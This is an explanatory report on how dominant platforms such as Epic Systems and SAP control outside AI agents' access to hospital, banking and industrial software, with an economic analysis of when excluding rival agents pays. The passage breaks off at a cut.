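# Incumbent platforms as gatekeepers of which AI systems can act in critical infrastructure

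## What does it mean for a platform to decide which AI systems may act?

Hospitals, banks, power companies and large firms do most of their work in software from a few dominant suppliers. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that books, pays, orders or changes anything there has to do it through that software, and the supplier controls many of the connections. Writers on competition often call such a supplier a gatekeeper. Its choices about which AI systems may connect matter most in critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. The US government includes health care, finance and energy among these services.

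A platform is the dominant software on which an organisation's work runs, or the company that supplies it. The operator is the hospital, bank, utility or firm that uses the platform to provide a service. An outside developer is any other company whose AI product needs to connect to the platform. Much of the current argument concerns AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by using other software. *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2024) adopts a UK government definition under which those steps can include sending emails or giving instructions to physical equipment. An integration point is any place where outside software can read from a platform or act in it.

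### One task in a hospital

Suppose a hospital has licensed an AI agent from an outside developer to answer patients' calls. A patient asks to move Tuesday's appointment, which requires a blood test beforehand, to the following week. The hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system holds the calendar, the patient's history and the test orders, and runs much of the hospital's work. The system comes from Epic Systems (unrelated to Epic Games), the largest EHR supplier to American hospitals.

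The agent needs an identity before the EHR will respond to it. According to Epic Systems' *Developer Resources*, most applications need a client ID, which the developer obtains by registering the product and choosing the APIs it will use. An API, or application programming interface, is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The client ID also determines which data the product can access. The hospital must then request delivery of that ID to its own copy of the software, and the developer can approve the request without involving Epic Systems. Developers can't connect once for every hospital because there is no central system. A hospital can therefore block the agent by not requesting the ID. Epic Systems stresses that its customers decide which applications connect, and at this step they do, but Epic Systems writes the list of available APIs and the terms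 that come with it.

Next the agent has to read who the patient is, when the appointment is, and which slots are free. Epic Systems' public catalogue, *By Interface Type*, has operations for all of this. The hospital chooses whether to allow them, within the limits of privacy law. A patient can decline to authorise a personal health app, but US privacy law lets a hospital share records with a contractor working on its behalf without asking each patient, as long as a contract requires the contractor to protect the records.

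Moving the appointment requires write access, which is permission to change records or trigger actions. The catalogue has operations to find and book a slot, but none to change or cancel an appointment. In *Epic Appointment Booking, Cancellation, and Rescheduling*, a guide for developers, Varma explains that cancelling and rescheduling usually run through separate web services, which the hospital enables for the particular app. Mindbowser, the firm that published the guide, adds in another edition that a setting in the EHR can bar direct cancellation, so that the agent can only give the patient the clinic's contact details. No single function reschedules an appointment. The agent in Webex Connect's *EPIC Reschedule Appointment Flow Template* books the new slot, checks the result and then cancels the old one. If the cancellation fails, the patient holds two appointments and the clinic loses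 a slot, but an agent that cancelled first and then failed to book would leave the patient with none.

The agent is more restricted in ordering the blood test. The matching operation in the catalogue creates an "Unsigned Order" through CDS Hooks, a standard that lets an EHR call an outside service while a clinician is using the record and show the clinician its suggestions. HL7, which maintains the standard, describes such orders in its *CDS Hooks Library* as drafts from the current ordering session. So the agent can propose the test during a clinician's session, but a clinician has to sign for it. US regulation also allows a laboratory to test only at the request of someone whom state law authorises to order tests, which in a hospital normally means a licensed clinician.

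The agent's actions also leave a log. One function in the catalogue returns who authored an entry, who transmitted it and on whose behalf. Another identifies the user behind an access token, the temporary credential a program sends with its requests. Epic Systems states that its software audits each search and retrieval when diagnostic images are exchanged. Federal certification rules also require the company to report the names of connected applications, their developers and purposes, and whether anyone actively uses them. This logging does not block the agent, but if the hospital and the outside developer later dispute what it did, they depend on a record whose contents Epic Systems largely designed.

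### Other ways in

An outside developer that finds no API for a task can use screen automation, which is software that operates a program through its screens, as a person would. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that the interoperability consultant Brendan Keeler said at a November 2026 conference that such software can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API does. Seth Howard, an executive vice president at Epic Systems, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run where they exist. Screen automation may still need the platform's consent. Epic Systems' terms allow an outside developer direct access to its software, including a hospital's own system, only if both the hospital and Epic Systems approve.

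The Model Context Protocol (MCP), originally developed by the AI company Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Brown University's *Oscar Docs MCP Server* describes an MCP server as a bridge between a model and an external capability, which spares each developer from building a custom connection to every service. Epic Systems plans to accept incoming MCP connections in 2027 but has not specified which functions they will expose. The hospital example supports Keeler's comment that "MCP is just an API". If the MCP connection had no function for cancelling an appointment, the agent would be no more able to cancel one than it is with the existing catalogue.

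### Reading and acting

Platforms treat reading and acting as separate permissions, and generally grant far more read access. The Epic Systems catalogue lists about ninety operations under observations, the heading for vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. Nine of them create or change an entry, and the rest only retrieve. This count covers one heading, and outside developers have other routes, including older message interfaces and, according to Epic Systems' *Conference Summary*, more than 110 proprietary and bulk-data APIs besides the 800 or so public ones. The proportion still gives a fair idea of how much less access platforms give to software that acts. Some suppliers give it none. Epsilon3's *MCP Server*, a connection to software for running technical procedures, lets an AI assistant search and summarise records but not create, edit, sign off or delete them.

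Read and write access carry different kinds of risk. An agent that reads too much exposes private information, which can't be undone, but the record stays correct and treatment continues. An agent that writes incorrectly alters the record that the next nurse or doctor works from. Epic Systems makes outside developers liable for harms that include saving incorrect data to patient records, inappropriately prescribing narcotics, zeroing out a balance due and breaching privacy. The harm from an incorrect write can range from an appointment slot wasted by a mistaken booking to a death caused by a mistaken drug order, so a careful operator would grant permission action by action.

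Write access is also worth more commercially. An agent that can only read can show a patient that Thursday is free, but someone else has to move the appointment, so the agent saves the hospital little staff time. The safety case for refusing an outside developer is therefore strongest at the integration points where refusal does the most damage to the developer's product.

### Why operators seldom change platforms

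Operators of critical services who dislike a supplier's decisions about access can switch to another supplier only slowly and at great expense. MedCity News' *What Healthcare Leaders Get Wrong About EHR Switching* (2026) lists what a medical practice has to plan for when it changes its electronic health record (EHR) system: data migration, workflow configuration, training, downtime, continuing fees and the terms for leaving the new contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems report financial strain from EHR rollouts* describes the case of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, which reported an operating loss of $113.2 million for the first half of 2025 and cited higher expenses and the one-time costs of moving to Epic Systems. Patient activity fell in the two months after the new system started and then recovered. Drugs and medical supplies also cost more that year,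 so the change of EHR explains only part of the loss.

Few hospitals change their electronic health record (EHR) supplier in any given year. The US has roughly 6,000 hospitals, and KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of health software, counted 164 that made an EHR purchase decision in 2025, down from 272 in 2024 (*Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*). Some of those only moved to a newer product from the same supplier. KLAS describes these decisions as "often years in the making".

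| Market | Largest supplier | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRs in US acute care hospitals, end of 2025 | Epic Systems, 43.7% | Oracle Health, 21.9% | Meditech, 14.7% |
| Core software in US banks, 2022 survey | Fiserv, 42% | Jack Henry, 21% | FIS, 9% |

The hospital figures come from KLAS Research, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. They understate Epic Systems' size because its customers tend to be large, and it holds 56.9% of hospital beds. Hospitals do leave weak suppliers, but this switching strengthens the strongest one. Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, and nearly all its losses among small health systems went to Epic Systems, which lost one customer that year. Of Oracle Health's sampled customers, 35% told KLAS Research either that they might leave or that they want to leave but cannot.

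However, this concentration is national rather than global. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the large suppliers active in several world regions won only 34% of hospital contracts worldwide, and that buyers favoured regional companies. A hospital outside the United States may be just as dependent on a different firm.

In banking, the equivalent platform is core software, the back-end applications and infrastructure that a bank runs on. The shares in the table come from the Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* and are several years old, but there is little sign that they have changed quickly since. The US has thousands of banks and credit unions, and Jack Henry won 58 competitive core contracts in its 2026 fiscal year (PYMNTS, *How Jack Henry, FIS and nCino Put Bank Modernization to Work*). Many banks stay with their supplier despite being dissatisfied.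 In the 2022 survey, 46% of community banks with one of the three big suppliers were dissatisfied, against about 27% of those with a smaller one (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA core provider survey cited in Kansas City Fed research brief*, 2024).

The survey does not show whether unhappy customers stay because leaving is expensive or because they see nothing better on offer. Community bankers blame cost. Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC* reports that their trade association complained of high integration and conversion costs in a letter to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. The association has a stake in the issue, but the OCC considered the problem serious enough to invite comments on conversions, data access and interoperability in *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025).

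A hospital will not replace its whole EHR to get a better scheduling agent, so a platform can turn down a connection that its customers want and still keep the customers. AI may make leaving even harder. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect dominant companies to design their systems to work best with their own agents, which will also accumulate years of knowledge about each user that a newcomer lacks. Their forecast is about consumer services such as search and shopping, but a hospital that builds its routines around its EHR supplier's agents would also have more to rebuild if it left.

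### Two meanings of "gatekeeper"

In everyday use, a gatekeeper is anyone who controls a way in. Howard used the word in this sense when he answered complaints about access to Epic Systems' software by saying, "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application." His point was that patients and health systems choose.

In European Union law, "gatekeeper" is a formal status. Under the Digital Markets Act of 2022, the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular "core platform services", and the company then has special duties towards rivals and business users. The act lists the eligible services, and Bostoen and Krämer mention operating systems, search engines and browsers among them. It presumes that a company qualifies if it is very large and its service reaches at least 45 million people in the EU each month. Microsoft, Apple and Google are already gatekeepers for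 some of their products. Hospital record systems and core banking software are not on the list, so Epic Systems could supply every hospital in Europe, and be a gatekeeper in practice, without having these legal duties.

### Safety and exclusion

Epic Systems also makes its own agents. One of them, Emmie, helps patients with scheduling (MedCity News, 2026), the same job as the outside agent in the hospital example. The company offers 120 AI features and expects to make Agent Factory, its tool for hospitals to build their own agents, widely available in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. The lack of a public function for cancelling appointments may protect patients from software that cancels by mistake, but it also makes rival agents worse at a task Emmie is meant to help with. Courts are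 already hearing disputes over Epic Systems' conduct.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, worries mainly about exclusion. He argues that established companies that control the channels through which AI products reach customers can "pick winners and losers", and that a market that shrinks to a few similar products shares their vulnerabilities. He is writing about the AI industry as a whole, where a bad product mostly disappoints its buyer. In a hospital or a bank, a bad product can injure a patient or empty an account, so someone has to be able to keep it out.

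Some of a platform's control over AI systems may be necessary to keep critical services safe, and some may only protect the platform from competition. To judge how much serves each purpose, it helps to check whether the platform's own agent must meet the same conditions as outside agents, and whether a milder safeguard, such as a clinician's signature on the order, would have dealt with the same risk. The platform's stated reasons and a rival's complaint cannot settle this, since each side would say the same things whether or not they were true.

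## How can a platform keep an outside AI system out?

A platform can keep an outside AI system out without refusing it by name. It can omit the function the system needs from its API, forbid the use by contract, require registration, charge for requests or ration them, favor its own agent, or block software that operates its user interface. Some of these methods are much harder for operators and regulators to see than others. SAP, a German company whose software runs accounting, purchasing and supply chains for many large firms, including utilities, combined several of them in an API policy it introduced in April 2026.

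### Leaving a function out of the API

A platform can keep an outside AI system out by omitting a function from its public catalogue, without ever having to refuse a developer. Epic Systems' catalogue, for example, has no operation for cancelling an appointment. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a gap is deliberate, because most missing functions have ordinary causes, such as low demand or limited engineering time. The most useful evidence is whether the platform's own agent can do the task. The same question will arise over the functions Epic Systems chooses to expose in 2027.

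Business software also contains undocumented interfaces that the supplier built for internal use. Add-on products from SAP's partners frequently depend on them, according to *New SAP API Policy* (2026), a statement from DSAG, the association of SAP customers in German-speaking countries. SAP's *API Policy* (2026) now allows outside applications to use only published APIs, those listed in SAP's online catalogue or identified in its product documentation, and only for the purposes described there. Outsiders may not use other interfaces, even where the connection works, unless SAP or its documentation allows an exception.

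SAP's slides explaining the policy are milder. They describe undocumented interfaces as unsupported and used at the customer's own risk, and name only one that SAP has expressly prohibited so far. Customers may still use interfaces they write themselves, as long as they don't use them to get around the rules. However, the policy itself uses the words "must not", so a firm that relies on the slides risks having its auditors find a breach. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) adds that SAP has not committed to a timetable for publishing the APIs that customers lack.

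### Forbidding the use by contract

A platform can use a contract term to close an API to AI systems while leaving it open to ordinary programs. Section 2.2.2 of SAP's API policy prohibits customers from connecting its APIs to "(semi-) autonomous or generative AI systems" that plan, choose or carry out a series of API calls. Customers may do so only through "SAP-endorsed architectures" and other routes that SAP has set aside for the purpose. The same clause restricts large-scale data extraction, and a neighbouring one bars use of the APIs for competitive analysis.

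SAP's ban depends on what kind of software makes the call. A fixed program may post an invoice through a published API, but an AI agent posting the same invoice as part of a longer task must use an endorsed route. The ban does not distinguish between reading and writing data. The term "semi-autonomous" could cover even an assistant that prepares two calls and waits for a person to approve them.

Anyone can read a platform's published terms, but their reach and timing can still be unclear. Forrester told technology chiefs that enforcement of SAP's policy would begin on 9 June 2026. SAP had scheduled a software patch for that date, but according to its slides the patch blocks only ODP-RFC, an interface firms used to copy data in bulk to other systems. Customers can suspend the block until 31 December 2026. The policy's clause on AI had no such start date. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) dated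 the policy to 22 April and described it as effective immediately, whereas SAP's slides give 27 April. In the slides, SAP also promised to talk to customers before restricting them and said there would be no automatic blocks. The policy contains no such promise and lets SAP throttle, suspend or end access.

SAP justifies the policy on grounds of load and security. According to the slides, automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and arrives in bursts that the APIs weren't built to handle. Unregistered "shadow agents" can also get past security controls. ASUG, the Americas' SAP Users' Group, repeats SAP's comparison of the APIs to a road built for human-driven cars, where AI has sent autonomous trucks and SAP has built them a separate lane. The charts in the slides show the number of requests, not failures, so they support the claim that traffic is rising but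 don't show how often it has harmed a customer.

Load is a real concern in a system that also handles a utility's billing, but rate limits, which the policy already provides for, would address it whether or not the requests came from AI. SAP's stronger reason for the restriction is the risk of error. SAP warns in its technical guidance on MCP that an agent connected directly to its transaction APIs often fails to identify the right records, and that an agent with write access may post incorrect transactions. This risk is particular to AI. It would justify stricter conditions for writing data than for reading it, but the clause does not distinguish between the two.

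DSAG accepted that SAP's security concerns were legitimate but thought the restrictions went further than was technically necessary. It also objected that:

- SAP had not clearly defined its catalogue and product documentation as parts of the contract, so customers could not be sure what bound them
- SAP had not said which interfaces the policy affected
- new charges might follow, and customers and partners needed more time to adapt

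DSAG represents customers, who have an interest in cheap access, so its opposition to possible charges is unsurprising. One of its complaints can be checked against the policy text. SAP had assured DSAG that existing integrations would be unaffected, and DSAG asked SAP to write this into the policy, but version 4.2026a has no such clause.

SAP replies that little has changed. An article it sponsored in VentureBeat presents the policy as a single standard for rules already in SAP's documentation. This is fair for undocumented interfaces, which SAP had never supported, but less so for the clause on AI, since Gartner treated the limits on AI outside SAP's endorsed routes as new.

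### Registration, certification and marketplace listing

A platform can refuse to admit outside AI systems until it has identified or approved them. The developer fills in forms, may have to pass a security review, and waits. The developer sees a delay or refusal at once, but the operator may see only that a product is not yet available.

SAP requires outside agents to authenticate through its own identity services and denies access to those without valid credentials. Under its guidance, when an agent acts for an employee, an MCP server must exchange the employee's login token for a narrower one that names both the agent and the employee and permits only the action at hand. If the server passed on the original token, the agent could do everything the employee can, and the log would not show which agent had acted. The identity requirement addresses the danger of shadow agents without excluding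 any developer, and SAP's own agents also carry individual identities. But SAP runs the identity register, so an outside developer depends on a competitor for its credentials.

The same guidance shows that SAP's current position is a conditional permission. Customers and partners may connect agents through outside MCP servers if they follow the API policy, authenticate every connection, respect the rate limits and secure the server. Early reports described something stricter. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) quoted SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, to the effect that agents had to go through Joule, SAP's AI assistant. They would do so by Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol with which agents from different suppliers pass tasks to each other. SAP's documents now describe these routes for an outside agent:

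| Route | What the outside agent reaches | Who runs the connection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A through SAP's Agent Gateway | A Joule agent, which carries out the task | SAP | Free in 2026; SAP had not disclosed 2027 prices when Forrester wrote |
| MCP Gateway in SAP's Integration Suite | Functions that the customer chooses to expose | SAP | A charge for each call, according to Techzine |
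| Another company's or the customer's own MCP server | Published APIs | The customer or its partner, who carries the security risk | The cost of running and securing the server |

The last route is uncertain. SAP allows it only to customers who comply with the API policy, which forbids agents outside endorsed architectures. The guidance lists the route among its recommended approaches, so SAP presumably endorses it, but the company could withdraw that endorsement by editing a web page. SAP (2026) also tells customers that it may update its FAQ on the policy. DSAG's objection about contracts applies here too, because an outside developer can't easily build a business on guidance that a competitor may rewrite.

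SAP has since described its approach as open. In October 2026, its chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said that the agent gateway provides "full interoperability" and that a separate hub lists agents from other suppliers (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*). Interoperability in this sense lets an outside agent hand a task to one of SAP's agents, but the outside agent must still meet the conditions above to call SAP's functions itself.

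### Fees and rate limits

A fee can make an authorised connection unprofitable, and a rate limit can make it too slow to use. Platforms normally publish their fees and limits, but the effect on a particular product becomes clear only when someone works out what that product needs.

Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, limits outside AI systems by restricting access to its APIs. Companies such as Glean sell AI search tools that index a firm's documents and messages so that employees can search everything in one place. In May 2025 Slack changed its API terms to prohibit bulk export of data and the use of API data to train large language models. It also cut the rate at which commercial apps outside its marketplace could read conversations to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate an app needs about 46 days to read a million messages. Marketplace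 apps, and apps that a customer builds for internal use, can make 50 or more requests a minute with up to 1,000 messages per request, and could read a million messages in about 20 minutes.

Load can't explain this difference, since the apps with the higher limit may put far more strain on Slack's servers. Privacy explains more of it. An outside index is a second copy of a company's private conversations, and a marketplace review lets Slack check who holds it. But Slack sells its own AI search, and the new terms applied even where the customer had agreed to the copying. Glean told its customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI product they had chosen. Slack then offered a search API that lets outside tools query messages as needed without keeping a copy. This is a less restrictive safeguard against the privacy risk, although a tool that can't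 keep an index has to rely on Slack's search to find the right messages.

The delay and expense of using SAP's routes are less certain. When an outside agent uses A2A, it runs its own AI model to work out what the user wants, and then Joule runs another to interpret the request. Techzine calls this double inference and argues that it doubles both delay and cost. It also reports that the MCP Gateway charges for access that customers previously had through direct API calls. This seems to conflict with the road comparison that ASUG relays, in which SAP added no tolls. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that customers do not have to pay for access to their own data. A gateway charge is consistent with that statement only if customers can reach the same data another way.

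Customers have reason to watch SAP's 2027 prices. In 2017 an English judge held that Diageo, the drinks company, owed SAP licence fees because people using Salesforce software had reached SAP data indirectly. SAP had claimed more than £54 million. In 2018 SAP introduced a pricing model for such indirect use. Forrester warns that charges will follow the free period for SAP's agent tools, and advises customers to write price ceilings into any contract they renew in 2026.

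### Favouring the platform's own agent

A platform can admit rival agents and still favor its own. The platform's agent comes built into the software, sometimes at no extra charge, and may use data that other agents can't reach. Customers then see little reason to buy a second agent, even though the platform hasn't refused the outside developer. Users can see which agent is the default, but a difference in the data available to each agent is much harder to detect.

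At its Sapphire conference in May 2026, SAP presented more than 200 specialised agents working under Joule. It made Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, free until the end of the year. Joule draws on the Knowledge Graph, SAP's map of how a firm's finance, purchasing, staff and supply records relate to each other. According to Techzine, the MCP Gateway supplies the data without this map. An outside agent might find an unpaid invoice but have to work out which contract and delivery it belongs to. SAP built the Knowledge Graph and is entitled to earn money from it, but SAP's guidance also lists poor identification of records as a reason to distrust outside agents, and SAP offers the map that would reduce those errors only through Joule.

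Bundling a product doesn't ensure that customers use it. Techzine cites a DSAG survey in which 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of the SAP customers active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig replied that fewer than 100 organisations took part and that 68% of SAP's Fortune 500 customers use its AI. The 68% covers all of SAP's AI features, so it doesn't show how widely firms have adopted Joule either.

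In spring 2026 two other suppliers, Salesforce and ServiceNow, opened predefined actions to outside agents through APIs and MCP. ServiceNow sells software for managing workplace services. An outside agent can start a workflow or create a record on either platform without going through the supplier's own AI model, and the steps run the same way each time. This weakens the argument that a platform has to route outside agents through its own agent to keep actions predictable. Techzine describes both companies as completely open, but that overstates Salesforce's openness, given the limits it set in Slack.

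### Detecting and blocking screen automation

A platform can detect screen automation from the speed and regularity of the clicks, or from an account that is active around the clock. It can then lock the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or change the layout so that the software can't find the right button. SAP lists bot detection among the safeguards that accompany its API policy, without explaining how it works. Operators may find a deliberate block hard to recognise, because screen automation also breaks when a supplier redesigns a page for ordinary reasons.

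At a conference in autumn 2026, Salesforce demonstrated an AI agent that used screen automation to enter suppliers in SAP on its own, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian news report. Salesforce argued that the agent had used the ordinary user interface through service accounts (logins created for software) and had not called SAP's protected interfaces. Some experts saw a clear breach of the spirit of SAP's policy, while others called it an unregulated grey area.

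SAP's policy is ambiguous about whether its ban on AI agents covers those that work through the screen. The ban applies to "API use", and an agent that fills in a form on a screen makes no direct API call. But SAP also forbids customers and third parties from bypassing its controls, and lists "impersonation techniques" among the forbidden means. Using screens designed for people might count as impersonation, although an openly declared service account hardly impersonates anyone. Whether the customer's permission makes such access lawful is a separate question.

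The demonstration also shows a practical weakness in restricting APIs. Creating a supplier adds data to the system, and an incorrect bank account could send a payment to the wrong company. SAP's guidance would require an agent connecting through MCP to have its own identity and a token limited to that action. An agent that works through SAP's screens can do whatever its login allows, so the customer has to restrict the service account's permissions. If the API restrictions push outside developers to use the screens instead, SAP loses some of the control it wanted from the policy.

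### Industrial control systems

Power stations, water works and refineries run on industrial control systems, in which small computers called controllers open valves and start pumps. Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson and other suppliers of these systems have their own ways of limiting outside software, and most of these methods are much older than AI agents.

Some controllers accept changes to their programs only through a proprietary protocol, a message format that the supplier does not publish. An outside developer needs the supplier's tools or has to reverse-engineer the format. Suppliers increasingly support OPC UA, an open standard for reading measurements and changing settings, but an engineer has to switch it on and the supplier may charge for it. Siemens, for example, sells a licence for the OPC UA server in its S7-1500 controllers. An engineer can easily see this kind of barrier because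 the outside system cannot connect.

Warranties and support contracts can also keep outside AI systems out. Control system suppliers often support only the software combinations they have tested, including particular security updates and antivirus programs. An operator that installs an unapproved AI product on the control network risks losing support when something fails. That risk can deter plant managers from buying an outside developer's product, even if the supplier never refuses to work with the developer. These contracts are usually confidential, so the public rarely learns whether a supplier approves its own AI products on easier terms.

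Safety certification is a different kind of barrier because independent bodies usually carry it out and its requirements apply equally to the supplier's own AI. Equipment that shuts a plant down in an emergency is commonly certified under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and engineers have to reassess the system after a change. The supplier can reassess its own system more easily than an outsider can, because it holds the design documents.

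There is little evidence that suppliers have used any of these methods to keep out a rival's AI product. Plant operators complained about dependence on proprietary systems long before AI agents existed, and in 2016 ExxonMobil and other companies helped form the Open Process Automation Forum to write common standards. Their main concern was the cost of replacing and upgrading equipment. Many AI products in these plants don't need write access to a controller, because they only advise staff, using measurements copied from the control system.

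## When does a platform gain by shutting out a rival's AI?

A platform does not always profit from shutting out a rival's AI product, even when it can. Outside products make the platform more useful to its customers, and the platform can often charge for that through an access fee or the price of its own software. Economists have argued since the 1950s about when this gives a dominant company enough reason to open its product voluntarily. They call the opposite choice foreclosure, where a company denies rivals an input or a route to customers, or makes it worse, to weaken them as competitors.

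The platform's incentives also affect how far to trust the security reasons it gives for refusing a rival's AI. Concern for customers is a more likely explanation when the refusal loses the platform money than when it makes money.

### The single-monopoly-profit argument

The case for leaving platforms alone came mainly from the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers that included Richard Posner and Robert Bork. They argued that a company with a monopoly over one product cannot earn a second monopoly profit by taking over the market for something used with it, because customers consider the two together. If the games for a console get worse or more expensive, for example, people will pay less for the console.

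*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) gives a numerical example using game consoles. Suppose competition among game makers gives each console owner a benefit of $100 from the games. If the console maker takes over the games market and this benefit falls to $70, it has to cut the console's price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. If it cuts the price and earns $20 per customer from games, it loses $10 per customer overall. It would gain if it earned $40, but then it would probably be supplying games more efficiently than the companies it replaced.

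Farrell and Weiser call the general principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies". A monopolist benefits when other companies improve the products that work with its own, so it has a reason to let them. In their view, this largely explains why American antitrust law seldom stops a dominant company from expanding into a neighbouring market.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants one agent to handle its scheduling and will not replace its EHR system to get one. An outside developer's agent is worth 30 to the hospital and costs 10 to supply. The EHR platform's own agent also costs 10 but is worth only 24, because it handles fewer kinds of requests. These figures are invented and could be thousands of dollars over the life of a contract.

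If the platform shuts out the outside agent, it can sell its own for up to 24 and earn 14. If it admits the outside agent, the developer can charge the hospital 30 and spend 10 on supplying the agent, and the platform can take the remaining 20 as an access fee. The platform therefore earns 6 more by admitting its rival. The gain equals the extra value of the better agent, which the platform doesn't have to build.

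The platform gains more from any fee above 14 than from exclusion, even if it doesn't collect the whole 20. Such a fee leaves less than 6 for the developer and the hospital to share. If the developer insists on keeping more than 6, the platform will do better with its own agent.

Mistakes by the outside agent can reverse the result. If its booking errors cost the hospital 8 on average, the agent is worth only 22, and the developer can pay a fee of at most 12. The platform then earns more by shutting the agent out. This is also better overall, because the platform's agent creates 14 of value after costs and the outside agent only 12. Farrell and Weiser similarly argue that a monopolist may serve its customers by keeping out careless application suppliers, who can spoil the market where buyers can't easily judge quality.

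### Risk to the platform's main contract

An outside agent might also threaten the platform's main business. An agent that works with several EHR systems would make it easier for a hospital to switch between them, because staff and patients could keep booking appointments the same way. Switching would get easier still as people did more of their work through the agent, since they would care less about which record system was behind it.

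Suppose the record-system contract is worth 100 in profit to the platform, and admitting the outside agent adds a chance q of losing it. The platform then earns 20 − 100q on average if it admits the agent and 14 if it shuts it out. These are equal when q is 6%, and above that the platform earns more by shutting out the better agent.

This threshold falls as the contract grows. Hospitals usually pay far more for an EHR system than for a scheduling agent, and a contract worth 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.6%. But hospitals seldom change systems, and fewer than 3% made a purchase decision in 2025, so one agent is unlikely to add six percentage points to that figure in a single year. Over a ten-year contract, though, an extra 0.6 points a year would be roughly enough.

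Microsoft faced this kind of risk in the 1990s. Netscape's browser made Windows more useful, but programmers could write applications for the browser instead of for Windows. As Farrell and Weiser recount, Microsoft saw that this could eventually make operating systems interchangeable, and American courts found that it had campaigned against Netscape to protect its monopoly.

*The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) presents the standard model of this behaviour. Tying means selling one product only together with another. In the model, a company has a monopoly over a main product, and a rival makes a better version of a companion product used with it. The rival could later enter the main market too, but entering either market is expensive, and the rival needs early sales of the companion product to recover its costs. By tying its own companion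 product to the main one, the monopolist takes away those early sales, and the rival never enters the main market. The monopolist gives up some profit now to keep its monopoly later. Carlton and Waldman also show that a similar strategy can extend a monopoly into a newly emerging market.

Few developers of scheduling agents could afford to build a hospital record system, so this part of the theory applies best to large technology companies and competing EHR suppliers. A small developer can still threaten the platform indirectly, by making it easier for hospitals to move to a competitor's system. In *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, Carlton and Waldman themselves recommend a "highly conservative approach" to applying such theories in court, even where harm to competition is possible.

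### Limits on the access fee

The single-monopoly-profit argument relies on the platform being able to charge for what an outside product adds. If a rule caps the access fee at 5, the platform earns 5 by admitting the outside agent and 14 by selling its own, so it gains by excluding the outside agent even if q is zero.

Economists call this exception Baxter's Law, after William Baxter, the Justice Department official who championed the break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Regulators held down the price of local telephone service, so if independent companies had sold better or cheaper telephones, AT&T could not have raised the price of the line to share in the benefit. According to Farrell and Weiser, AT&T required customers to rent its own telephones at inflated prices until the federal regulator forced it to let customers connect other companies' equipment.

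A fee cap has this effect only if the platform can't recover the money elsewhere. In the example, the platform could admit the outside agent and keep selling its own. Competition would push the price of its own agent down to 15, at which it earns 5, the same as from the fee. The hospital would gain 9 by buying the platform's agent at that price, so the developer could charge at most 21 and would keep 6 after its costs and the fee. When the hospital next renewed its contract, the platform could try to raise the price of the record system by the full 9. The platform would then earn 14, no more than it would have earned by shutting the agent out.

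A cap on fees helps hospitals and developers only if the platform also has a duty to connect them, because the cap alone removes the platform's reason to admit anyone. In US health care, the rules on information blocking restrict both refusals to connect and some of the fees that EHR suppliers may charge.

The exceptions can also combine. A cap of 15 and a 3% chance of losing the contract together make exclusion profitable, though neither would alone.

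| Situation | Platform earns by admitting | Platform earns by shutting out | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no risk to the main contract | 20 | 14 | Admit |
| Outside agent's errors cost the hospital 8 | 12 | 14 | Shut out |
| 10% added chance of losing a contract worth 100 | 10 | 14 | Shut out |
| Fee capped at 5 | 5 | 14 | Shut out |
| Fee capped at 15 and 3% added chance of losing the contract | 12 | 14 | Shut out |

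### Failed bargains and misjudgements

A platform may also turn away a product it would have profited from. Farrell and Weiser describe eight exceptions to the single-monopoly-profit argument, several of which involve mistakes or failed negotiations.

The platform and the developer may fail to agree on a fee. In the worked example there is only 6 to share, and the legal and technical work of an agreement for a single hospital could easily cost more than that. The platform may also use its control of access to obtain a developer's invention very cheaply. It gains on that occasion, but other developers will have less reason to invent for the platform.

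Managers can also misjudge their company's interests. Farrell and Weiser observe that businesspeople are often reluctant to help outside firms compete with an in-house product, even when the company as a whole would profit. They cite critics who think Apple made this mistake in the early 1980s, when it kept its operating system for its own computers and lost the chance to become the leading supplier. A platform may also stay closed because it expects that regulators would not let it close again after opening.

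Farrell and Weiser see no comparable reasons for a monopolist to open its platform too much. If they are right, platforms that err mostly do so by excluding too much. But their examples come mainly from telecommunications and consumer software, where a bad product rarely injures anyone. A hospital platform could do serious harm by admitting too many outside agents, and it might admit them because their developers pay for access while patients bear much of the risk.

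### A model of worse access

A platform can also admit a rival but give it slower or less complete access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when this is profitable for companies such as Google and OpenAI, which supply AI models to other developers and also sell their own applications. Those developers' applications depend on inference (running a trained model to produce answers) much as a scheduling agent depends on the EHR's APIs.

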